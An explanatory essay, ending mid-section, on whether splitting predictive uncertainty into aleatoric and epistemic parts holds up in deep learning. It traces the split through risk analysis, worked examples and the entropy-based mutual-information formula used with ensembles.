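# Whether the aleatoric–epistemic decomposition of predictive uncertainty holds up in deep learning

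## What aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean and why the difference matters

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The usual shorthand is that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible and epistemic uncertainty is reducible, because learning more can fill gaps in knowledge but can't remove randomness from the outcome. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of probability, notes that the words derive from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. In the blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trace the terms to philosophical papers of the 17th century. They also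 found that in 2024 a new preprint mentioning both terms appeared nearly every day.

Suppose someone has tossed a coin many thousands of times and found that it lands heads half the time. They should forecast a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Now suppose the coin is bent, nobody has ever tossed it, and every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" seems equally likely. The forecast is again 50%, because the possible biases average out to one half. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), an influential survey, uses such a pair of examples to show that the same probability can reflect two quite different states of knowledge.

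The difference appears once both coins are tossed. If the well-tested coin now lands heads eight times in ten, the forecast stays at 50%, because ten tosses add almost nothing to the evidence from thousands. For the bent coin, probability theory gives a forecast of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. Eight heads in ten tosses move it to 9/12, or 75%, and eighty in a hundred move it to 81/102, or about 79%. The range of plausible biases also narrows, from a standard deviation of 0.29 before any toss to 0.12 after ten and 0.04 after a hundred. This narrowing matters more than the change in the forecast. If the ten tosses had split five and five, the forecast would have stayed at 50%, but the standard deviation would still have fallen by about half.

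More tossing can shrink that doubt almost to nothing, but a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time remains a gamble however well one knows it. The bent coin therefore carries both kinds of uncertainty at once, epistemic about its bias and aleatoric about each toss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also give a case with no aleatoric part at all: does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean "head" or "tail"? Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but a dictionary settles the matter. (It means "head".)

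### From coins to classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. It learns from training data, examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with its correct label. Before training, engineers pick a model class, the set of functions or distributions that the learning method can choose from. For a neural network of fixed design, each setting of its weights gives one member of the class, and training searches for a member that fits the examples. Given a new photograph, the trained network produces predicted class probabilities, such as 90% dog and 10% cat.

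A network might give 50% dog and 50% cat for two very different photographs. One is so blurred that no classifier could do better. The other is a sharp picture of a hairless cat, and the training data contained no hairless cats. The blurred photograph corresponds to the fair coin, and the hairless cat has much in common with the bent one. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, anyone who knew the true class probabilities for an input exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if those probabilities were spread over several classes. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) give the example of a network trained on a hundred dogs and one cat. It does tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats, and the remedy is to train it on more pictures of cats.

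To represent epistemic uncertainty, a method has to keep more than one candidate model in play. Bayesian statistics does this with a posterior, which gives every member h of the model class a weight in the light of the data D:

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(D | h)

Here p(h) is h's weight before training, and p(D | h) is the probability that h assigns to the observed data. The final prediction is the average of the members' predictions, using their posterior weights. The bent-coin forecasts above come from this calculation, with the coin's possible biases as the members.

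Nobody can carry out the calculation for a modern network, since it would cover every possible setting of millions of weights or more, so practitioners approximate it. They often train several networks separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points, and treat the disagreement within this ensemble as epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calls ensembles the estimator that the field actually deploys.

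Posteriors and ensembles both yield a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible predictive distributions. For the bent coin, it is the curve showing how plausible each bias is. For an ensemble classifying a photograph, it is the spread of the members' predictions. Suppose all four networks in one ensemble predict "cat" with 50% probability, while in another ensemble two networks predict it with 98% and two with 2%. Both ensembles average 50%, so only the spread shows whether the members agree that the odds are even or strongly disagree with each other.

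Putting a number on any of this requires a measure of spread, and the standard one is entropy. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

with the result in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. A 90/10 prediction has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bit, and a certain prediction has zero. The entropy of the final, averaged prediction serves as the total uncertainty. It comes to 1 bit for the fair coin, for the untossed bent coin and for both four-network ensembles, so entropy of the average cannot by itself separate the two kinds. The formulas that deep learning adopted compare it with the entropies of the members' separate predictions.

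### What the split promised

Someone who has to bet on the next toss right now should give both coins the same odds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that an agent forced to decide immediately may not need to know the source of its uncertainty, a point Bayesians often make. The source matters when the agent can wait, decline or investigate. A gambler offered ten free tosses before betting should take them for the bent coin, because they would help estimate its bias, but doesn't need them for the fair one.

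Deep-learning researchers wanted the same advantage at scale. They hoped the split would show whether more data would help, flag unfamiliar inputs, and separate ambiguous cases from ones the model had not learned. Kendall and Gal (2017) popularized the split in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. They defined epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", which Young calls the most-cited definitional sentence in the field.

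Their evidence came partly from networks that estimate the distance to whatever each pixel of a photograph shows. They ran each network 50 times, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and treated the variation between predictions as epistemic uncertainty. The network also estimated the noise at each pixel, which they treated as aleatoric. They trained on all or part of Make3D, a set of laser-scanned scenes, and tested on held-out Make3D images and on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes.

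| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

On familiar scenes, quadrupling the data reduced the estimated epistemic uncertainty by nearly two thirds and barely changed the aleatoric estimate. We would want this pattern in estimates used to guide data collection, and practitioners have relied on it heavily. Young lists active-learning systems, which choose the examples that people should label next and send inputs with high epistemic uncertainty for further sampling. Researchers also validate new estimators by showing that the epistemic estimate falls as the dataset grows.

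The results were less clear for unfamiliar inputs. When the distance network trained on the full dataset was tested on indoor scenes instead of its own, its epistemic uncertainty rose by about 75% and its aleatoric uncertainty fell slightly. Kendall and Gal ran the same test on segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. A network trained on street scenes showed nearly nine times as much epistemic uncertainty on indoor pictures. Its aleatoric uncertainty also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such inputs. Training on more street scenes did not reduce epistemic uncertainty indoors, which was 10.9 thousandths for the network trained on a quarter of the street data and 11.8 thousandths for the one trained on all of it.

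Kendall and Gal's evidence that the two uncertainties separate ambiguous cases from unlearned ones came mostly from maps of uncertainty across images. Aleatoric uncertainty was high at the edges of objects, on reflective surfaces and far from the camera, where the image itself is ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty was high on things that were rare in the training set, such as people in the distance-estimation data. An engineer could act on these maps by improving the camera in the first case and collecting more pictures of people in the second. Kendall and Gal also reported a result that should have raised more doubt about the separation than it did. When a network modelled only one of the two uncertainties, either one ranked the pixels in much the same order of reliability. They suggested that each uncertainty tends to compensate when the other is not modelled.

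### Why a safety assessor would want it

Kendall and Gal opened their paper with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argued that the system might have avoided the crash if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to its mistaken prediction. They concluded that safety-critical applications especially need to estimate epistemic uncertainty, because it should be high in situations unlike any in the training data.

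Safety engineers present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance deficit is a gap in the evidence or reasoning that limits confidence in a safety claim (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*). Safety cases come from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. By November 2025, several leading AI developers referred to them in their risk-management frameworks, according to an update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, although adoption was still limited.

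The University of York's guidance on assurance deficits lists four ways to manage one: change the design or its requirements, restrict how the system operates, generate more information to fill the gap, or accept the risk. An assessor who finds that a pedestrian detector is uncertain at dusk has to choose among these. If the uncertainty is epistemic, filming more dusk scenes should reduce it. If it is aleatoric, more footage of the same kind would waste money, and the assessor has to choose between a better sensor, a ban on driving at dusk, and acknowledging and accepting the residual risk. Reliably separating the two kinds of uncertainty would make this choice far easier, but a misleading separation could give the assessor numerical support for the wrong option.

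### Three separate questions

Whether the split deserves this trust depends on three things that critics and defenders often run together.

One question is whether the distinction is well defined. In the slides *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (2022), Hüllermeier asks the audience to continue the sequence 116, 304, 194, 341, 224. Each number is the remainder when the previous one is multiplied by 237 and divided by 971, so the sequence looks random only to someone who doesn't know the rule. Valdenegro-Toro's standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler, is also ambiguous. The readings vary, and taking more of them won't make the ruler less noisy. But more readings can pin down the table's length, provided the errors are not all in one direction, so the label depends on whether one wants to predict the next reading or know the length.

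Researchers still disagree about how much such cases undermine the distinction. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the literature repeatedly fails to distinguish clearly between a model's predictions and the process that generated the data. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, report that Bickford Smith and colleagues also consider two categories too few for the purposes they are meant to serve. Sale and colleagues (2026), by contrast, hold that the distinction is sound and attribute its apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks.

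Even if the concepts are sound, the formulas may not measure them. Kirchhof and colleagues discuss a classification case equivalent to a coin that is known to be either two-headed or two-tailed, and find that reasonable definitions of epistemic uncertainty give opposite answers. If epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between the remaining candidates, it is at its maximum, because the two candidates could not disagree more. If it is the number of remaining candidates, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left out of infinitely many possible biases. The belief is fully specified in this example, so the conflict comes from how the definitions quantify it and not from a flaw in any network.

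Trained networks may also fail to estimate the quantity in the formula. A formula that is sound for the exact posterior can still give a poor answer when it is computed from four networks that happen to share a mistake. Young separates these levels more carefully than most authors, treating reducibility as the field's definition of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information (the standard formula) as its measure, and ensemble disagreement as its estimator. Young argues that the definition conflicts with the measure and that the estimator can fail entirely to capture the measure.

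Answering the question at one level does not answer it at the others. When an ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise and fall together, the concepts may overlap, the formula may mix them, or the ensemble may approximate the posterior poorly. A better approximation would be enough to fix the problem only in the last case.

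## How the boundary between the two came to be seen as dependent on the model

Two decades before deep-learning researchers took up the distinction, risk analysts were arguing over whether it is well defined. Their main tool was probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a nuclear plant or other complex system is to fail. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) explains that the basic input is the probability p that a component fails when called on. The analyst imagines a large population of equivalent components and takes p to be the fraction that would fail, which makes it an aleatoric quantity. Nobody knows p exactly, so the analyst represents the epistemic uncertainty about it with a probability distribution over p, just as for the bent coin.

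It was difficult to decide which uncertainties were aleatoric and which were epistemic. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, report that Hora argued in 1996 that a clear and unique separation is often impossible. For Hora, knowledge could include expert judgment, extra variables and the right type of model as well as more data. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, place two other risk analysts, Apostolakis (1990) and Helton (1997), among those who define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes with predicting from a chosen model. On that definition, changing the model may also change the amount of aleatoric uncertainty.

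In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which included Apostolakis, published guidance on estimating how strongly earthquakes might shake the ground at a site. The committee told analysts to keep aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate throughout and to show users the epistemic part in full. Yet it also called the division "somewhat arbitrary" and noted that leading philosophers of science recognize only one kind of uncertainty, which stems from lack of knowledge.

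A panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the guidance and made this point much more strongly. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the panel compares two ways of modelling a site in the eastern United States. One scatters earthquakes at random over the region. The other contains an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain position, orientation and state of stress. Geologists know so little about such faults that the two models give about the same average hazard estimate, but the fault model contains far more epistemic uncertainty.

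Suppose one analyst gives a site a 1% chance of a damaging earthquake and treats it as pure chance. A colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that an active fault runs nearby, in which case the risk is 10%, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Both arrive at an average of 1%, but the colleague's median estimate is zero because there is a 90% chance of no fault. The choice of analyst therefore affects what an owner builds only if the owner designs for the median. The panel objected to median-based decisions because they depend on an "essentially arbitrary choice" of how much epistemic uncertainty to put in the model.

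The panel did not rule out that ignorance can matter to a decision. If new research raises the estimated hazard above a regulatory limit during a building's life, the owner may have to pay for an expensive retrofit, whereas a fall in the estimate would save little. The owner should therefore consider how far the estimate could move in future, which differs from the total epistemic uncertainty today because some of that uncertainty may never be resolved.

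### What the modeller expects to reduce

Nearly everyone writing on this question now cites Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009). *Aleatory or epistemic?* defines uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and as aleatoric otherwise. The terms are therefore unambiguous only when "defined within the confines of a model of analysis", a phrase that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote with approval.

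Before the concrete for a bridge is poured, an engineer can only say how much strength varies from batch to batch, and will probably call the uncertainty aleatoric. Once the bridge stands, its concrete has a definite strength, and the engineer could drill out a sample and test it. The uncertainty is now epistemic, even if the engineer is as unsure as before. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen say that in such cases the aleatoric uncertainty "transforms" into epistemic uncertainty. The National Research Council panel made a similar observation about a coin that has landed but is still covered.

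Later authors don't always distinguish between two claims about what makes an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic. One is that the label depends on the model, specifically on which variables it contains and which it replaces with chance. The other, more radical claim is that the label depends on the modeller, including what they are able to test and whether they intend to test it. Kirchhof and colleagues read Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen as making the second claim, with the labels being a subjective choice by which modellers tell others which uncertainties they will try to reduce. Two engineers with the same model and dataset could then disagree about the labels because only one of them has the equipment to run further tests.

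### Why they kept the split anyway

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still wanted to keep the distinction. They thought it showed where effort could reduce uncertainty and helped engineers avoid overlooking dependence between component failures. When the same ignorance applies to several components, their failures become statistically dependent, and an engineer who treats that ignorance as ordinary randomness can miss this.

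Suppose a safety system has two redundant channels, so that it fails only if both do. The channels share a design, and the engineer doesn't know whether that design has a certain flaw. With the flaw, each channel fails with probability 0.02 when called on. Without it, neither ever fails. The two cases are equally likely, so each channel's average failure probability is 0.01.

Multiplying the averages gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But the channels are either both flawed or both sound, so the correct calculation is

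½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0² = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000. The failure of one channel reveals that the design is flawed, which raises the other's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02. In general, the average of p² equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p. The engineer who multiplies averages leaves out the variance, which is exactly the epistemic part. Adding channels makes the error worse. With three, the correct answer is 4 in a million, and multiplying the averages gives 1 in a million.

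The mistake can also make a system look less safe than it is. For 100 demands on a single channel, treating each demand as an independent 1% risk gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. The right figure is 43%, because there is an even chance that the channel is one that never fails.

The failures are linked because the channels share a design, not because the engineer doesn't know whether it is flawed. A heat wave that hits both channels at once would also link their failures, and most engineers would call the weather aleatoric. If the channels had separate designs with independent chances of a flaw, multiplying their average failure probabilities would be correct. The epistemic label adds that the flaw persists and that testing can reveal it. After 100 demands on one channel without a failure, the probability of a flaw drops from 50% to about 12%, and the probability that both channels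 fail on the next demand drops to about 0.5 in 10,000. If the engineer already knows how often heat waves occur, days without one would not lower the probability of another.

### Relabelling a reactor weld

Some risk analysts accepted that the labels were ambiguous but thought this would rarely affect a study's practical conclusions. Unwin and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested this on a model of a weld in a nuclear reactor's piping. The model estimates when a crack will start, how fast it will grow and what pressure the pipe will withstand after 60 years. About a dozen of its inputs are uncertain, such as the stress left in the metal by welding. They labeled the inputs in seven different ways and ran the model for each, keeping every input's probability distribution the same. They also ran an eighth case in which the distributions themselves were uncertain.

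They used two nested loops of random sampling. The outer loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the inputs labelled epistemic. For each set, the inner loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the inputs labelled aleatoric, which made nine million simulated pipes per case. When the researchers pooled each case's nine million simulations and ignored the labels, the results were virtually identical across cases. The share of simulations in which a crack started within 60 years was between 96.17% and 96.26% in the seven relabelled cases.

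The labels affected the result when the researchers averaged the failure pressure over each inner loop and took the pressure that 95% of these averages exceeded, as a cautious decision-maker might. This cautious estimate differed between cases by more than 30 megapascals, about twice the pipe's operating pressure. Averaging over the inner loop removes variation labelled aleatoric but keeps variation labelled epistemic, which lowers the estimate. Most of the effect came from two inputs, the leftover welding stress and the strength of the metal.

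Unwin and colleagues concluded that practical findings from models like theirs are unlikely to hold if the uncertainties are relabelled, and that analysts who believe in the distinction need a more defensible basis for applying it. The study covers one simplified weld and does not model an actual decision, so it can't show how often relabelling would change one. But its results match the seismic panel's complaint that any quantity that treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently depends on how the analyst sorted them, while the average over both kinds is stable.

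Engineers have nevertheless kept the distinction. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) explain how to model the two separately and complain that engineering calculations still often mix them. In their example, the wind on a building varies at random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so there is epistemic uncertainty in their description of the randomness.

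### Features, errors and gaps in the data

Hüllermeier and Waegeman brought the argument into machine learning with an example. Two classes of objects overlap when plotted by one measurement, so even an ideal classifier would be unsure about objects in the overlap. Adding a second measurement separates the classes completely. This removes the aleatoric uncertainty but probably increases the epistemic uncertainty, because fitting a boundary in two dimensions takes more examples than fitting one in a single dimension.

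Epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of model class. Suppose an engineer assumes that all positive examples lie inside some rectangle and all negative ones outside it. If the rectangle must have horizontal and vertical sides, every candidate that fits the training data may classify a certain new point as positive. If the engineer also allows tilted rectangles, some that fit the same data will exclude that point, so its label becomes uncertain. A model class with only one member leaves no epistemic uncertainty about which member to use, however bad that member is.

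Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggested that this problem nearly disappears for very flexible learners such as deep networks, because their model class can be assumed to contain something close to the truth. Gruber and colleagues reject this argument because it assumes that the data contain all the relevant features, measured without error, and a flexible model can't make up for information the data lack.

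They define aleatoric uncertainty as the true variance of the outcome Y given the recorded inputs x, and everything else as epistemic. If Z is a relevant variable that nobody recorded, the aleatoric part itself has two components:

Var(Y | x) = average of Var(Y | x, Z) + variance of the average outcome across values of Z

Suppose a delivery takes 40 minutes on average in dry weather, with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 minutes in wet weather, with a standard deviation of 30. Half of all days are wet. The variance across all days is then 600, of which 500 is the average variance within each kind of weather and 100 comes from the difference between the wet and dry averages. A dispatcher without weather records has to treat all 600 as aleatoric, but the 100 is epistemic to someone who can see the weather. The combined standard deviation, about 24 minutes, is also too high for dry days and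 too low for wet ones.

Faulty measurements have similar effects. Gruber and colleagues show that blur in an image adds to the aleatoric uncertainty of anyone who has only that image. Errors in the training labels are worse, because they also bias the predictions. If 90% of some group of images truly show a dog and annotators mislabel one image in ten at random, then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, will carry the label "dog". A network trained on unlimited data with these errors will learn a probability of 82% instead of 90%. More examples won't reduce this error, although people usually describe epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data reduces.

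Some of this label noise may not be random. Gruber and colleagues cite a study in which experts assigned standard codes to people's descriptions of their jobs. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of cases, while pairs from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model without a record of who did the coding would treat all the disagreement as noise, though part of it reflects the institutes' different habits.

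Missing data can mislead in the same way. Suppose 20% of patients with a given medical record relapse, and half of those who relapse never return to have their outcome recorded, while all other patients return. The relapse rate among recorded cases is then 0.1/0.9, or 11%. Collecting a million more records through the same clinic would make an analyst very confident in that figure without bringing it closer to 20%.

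Gruber and colleagues also argue that the two uncertainties do not add up even in a textbook linear model, and Kirchhof and colleagues repeat this as evidence against a clean split. The claim is weaker than it sounds. Take the simplest case, in which someone predicts the next reading from the average of n earlier ones. If single readings have variance σ², the prediction error has variance

σ² + σ²/n

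With σ = 10 and n = 4, the variances are 100 and 25, and they add to 125. The standard deviations don't add, since the total is 11.2 rather than 10 + 5. Prediction intervals depend on standard deviations, so their widths don't add either. In the same paper, Gruber and colleagues decompose squared error into noise, estimation variance and squared bias, which do add up. Although the aleatoric and epistemic variances add exactly, they are not independent. The epistemic term σ²/n contains the noise variance, so noisier data increase both, which matters for later experiments.

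### A straight line through a curve

The definitions conflict most openly when the model is misspecified. Suppose y is exactly x², with no noise, for x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an engineer fits a straight line. The best possible line is flat, at a height of one third. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.30, and more data won't reduce them. Kirchhof and colleagues use a line fitted to a quadratic curve to ask whether such leftover error is aleatoric or epistemic.

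Researchers disagree about how to classify the error that remains when a straight line is fitted to a noise-free curve. Some call it aleatoric because no straight line can remove it. They often assume that epistemic uncertainty must vanish as the sample grows without limit, and this error does not. Others call it epistemic because x determines y completely, so the right curve would predict y without error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for example, class uncertainty about the right type of model as epistemic.

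This is one of several disagreements that Kirchhof and colleagues found in the literature, which they sort into seven schools of thought. Applying each school's definition to the flat line, with unlimited data, gives these results:

| Definition | Is the line's leftover error aleatoric or epistemic? |
|---|---|
| Epistemic: how many models still fit the data | Not epistemic, as only one line is left |
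| Epistemic: how much the remaining models disagree | Not epistemic, as there is nothing left to disagree |
| Epistemic: how far the input is from the training data | Not epistemic, as examples are dense everywhere between −1 and 1 |
| Epistemic: total uncertainty minus aleatoric | Depends on the definition of aleatoric |
| Aleatoric: the error of the best model in the class | Aleatoric |
| Aleatoric: the true spread of outcomes at each input | Not aleatoric, as each x has only one outcome |
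| Both: labels for what a practitioner intends to reduce | Epistemic if someone plans to try a curve, otherwise aleatoric |

If a researcher measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement and defines aleatoric uncertainty as the true spread of outcomes, the error belongs to neither category. These definitions are all reasonable, but they were not designed to be used together.

Kirchhof and colleagues warn that practitioners who label errors due to the model class as aleatoric may decide that they aren't worth trying to reduce, and so miss the chance to use a better model. A third category for these errors would remove the ambiguity, but practitioners would still have to find out how large the errors are.

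### When the system can ask a question

In these examples the engineer moved the boundary by changing the inputs or the model. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that a chatbot can also move it during ordinary use. If someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the question is ambiguous. No amount of training would reveal which country they mean, so the uncertainty is irreducible by the usual definition. But the chatbot can ask, and the answer may remove the uncertainty. Such questions are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries were ambiguous.

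One could reply that the clarified request is a different input with its own, lower aleatoric uncertainty, just as adding a measurement creates a different classification problem. Kirchhof and colleagues regard the dialogue as a harder case because adding a measurement changes the set of possible inputs, whereas a chatbot's possible inputs are all strings of text up to some length, both before and after the clarifying question. They borrow Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's idea that the uncertainty is epistemic until the system stops asking questions and then becomes aleatoric, though it could become epistemic again if someone thought of another question.

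Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose treating a clarifying question as an experiment. The uncertainty it can remove is the entropy of the chatbot's answer before asking minus the expected entropy afterwards. Suppose a film opened in May in one country and in June in another, and a user asking for the release month is equally likely to mean either country. If the chatbot knew the country, it would give the right month a probability of 90%. Its uncertainty is 1 bit before the question and 0.47 bit after it, so asking removes 0.53 bit. No clarification can remove the remaining 0.47 bit, but a web search might. Which uncertainty counts as reducible therefore depends on the experiments available.

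The existing labels don't help in this case. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that Hou and colleagues (2024) had already calculated the same difference for ambiguous questions and called it aleatoric because it comes from the data. Hou and colleagues then recommended reducing it by asking the user.

Despite their criticism, Kirchhof and colleagues think the split remains useful during training, especially for choosing which examples people should label next. Training is closer to the conditions under which the distinction works, since the inputs and the task are usually fixed and the main question is whether more labels would help. They also think the two words convey a method's rough purpose. In their earlier ICLR Blogposts article, they ask only that authors who use the words define them exactly and state the problem the estimate should solve.

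### How far the relativity goes

The argument does not apply to all physical randomness. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, agree that the roll of a die is random only relative to a model that leaves out the details of the throw. But in standard quantum mechanics, no extra measurement or richer model class would predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so that uncertainty is irreducible as a matter of physical law. The word "aleatoric" thus covers both randomness that nobody could remove and randomness that a given model leaves in.

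This refutes the claim that all aleatoric uncertainty is an artefact of modelling, but it helps little with blurred photographs or late deliveries, where the uncertainty mostly comes from things that somebody could have measured. Haußmann and colleagues themselves note that both sorts of randomness behave identically in the standard decompositions, so a reported aleatoric figure doesn't show which sort is present.

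For most practical purposes, then, the boundary is relative but not arbitrary, since analysts with the same information should agree on it. Without weather records, they should put the variance of the delivery times at 600, and with the records, they should put it at 100 on dry days and 900 on wet ones. The calculation for the redundant channels also still holds, since it depends only on the channels sharing an unknown flaw.

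Uncertainty that is aleatoric relative to one sensor may be reducible with another, so calling uncertainty aleatoric does not imply that nothing can be done about it. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs and the model class.

Even a complete statement doesn't show whether the model class is adequate. With unlimited data, an engineer who fits a straight line to the noiseless parabola will report an aleatoric standard deviation of 0.30 and no epistemic uncertainty. An engineer who fits one to a flat line with noise of that size will report the same numbers. Plotting the errors against x would reveal the difference.

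## The decomposition formulas adopted in deep learning between 2011 and 2018

Deep learning's standard formula for splitting uncertainty began in active learning, as a rule for choosing which examples people should label next. A simpler rule is to pick the input whose prediction has the highest entropy. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) explain that this simpler rule works poorly for classifiers because it keeps choosing inputs near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions, where the prediction may stay uncertain no matter how many labels are added.

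They wanted the label that would teach the program most about its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, such as a network's weights. Before the label y arrives, the program's doubt about θ has entropy H(θ). Afterwards the entropy depends on which label came back, so the expected gain is

H(θ) − average H(θ | y)

This criterion was decades old but hard to compute. A network's weights have far too many possible settings, and the program would have to recalculate its posterior for every possible label of every candidate input. Houlsby and colleagues got round both problems with an identity. The joint uncertainty about θ and y is the same whichever of them one learns first:

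H(θ) + average H(y | θ) = H(y) + average H(θ | y)

Rearranging gives

H(θ) − average H(θ | y) = H(y) − average H(y | θ)

The right-hand side requires only one posterior and contains only entropies of predicted labels, which are easy to calculate for a handful of classes. Both sides equal the mutual information between the label and the parameters. The mutual information is large when the overall prediction is uncertain but each setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction, which can only happen if those predictions disagree. Houlsby and colleagues therefore called their rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

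### The entropy formula, step by step

For an ensemble of M equally weighted networks and a given input, the calculation has three steps:

1. Average the networks' predicted probabilities, class by class, and take the entropy of the result. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each network's own prediction, and average these M entropies. This is the aleatoric uncertainty, the amount that would remain on average if someone revealed which network was right.
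3. Subtract the aleatoric uncertainty from the total. The difference is the mutual information, and it serves as the epistemic uncertainty.

All three ensembles below predict 50% "cat" and 50% "dog" on average. The last is the ensemble from the first section whose members each give "cat" a probability of either 98% or 2%.

| Members' probabilities for "cat" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
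| All say 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half say 0.9, half say 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bit | 0.53 bit |
| Half say 0.98, half say 0.02 | 1 bit | 0.14 bit | 0.86 bit |

The second row also shows why the labelling rule and the uncertainty measure give the same number. Before the label is known, the two groups of networks are equally credible, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which group is right. If the label is "cat", Bayes' rule raises the weight of the 0.9 group from 50% to 90%, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bit. The label "dog" would raise the other group's weight by the same amount. Either label therefore provides 0.53 bit of information about the parameters, which is the epistemic figure in the table. In the first row, neither label would favour one network over another, so labelling would provide no information about the parameters.

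The difference in step 3 can never be negative. Writing p̄ for the averaged prediction and pₘ for network m's, it works out as

average over networks of Σ pₘ log₂(pₘ / p̄)

where the sum runs over the classes. Each network's sum is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only if the two are identical. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is therefore the average distance of the members from their own consensus.

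### From a labelling rule to a theory of uncertainty

Houlsby and colleagues used the terms "observation" and "model" uncertainty, and applied BALD to Gaussian processes rather than neural networks. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Yarin Gal stated in 2016 that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. In 2017, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani linked that sum to the entropy formula in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. They applied Bayesian active learning to image-recognition networks and reported significant improvements over existing methods on handwritten digits and on diagnosing skin cancer from images of lesions.

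Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that Houlsby's group used mutual information to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, whereas later authors use it to measure uncertainty about the outcome. Mutual information is symmetric, so its value is the same for both purposes. But a score that works well for choosing which example to label next does not necessarily measure how much a model has left to learn well.

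Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues gave the fullest derivation in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. An earlier preprint, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), had already noted that the split arises naturally from active learning. Their networks receive a random number along with each input, which lets them represent complicated noise, such as outcomes that fall into two separate clusters. The spread that remains in the output when the weights are fixed counts as aleatoric.

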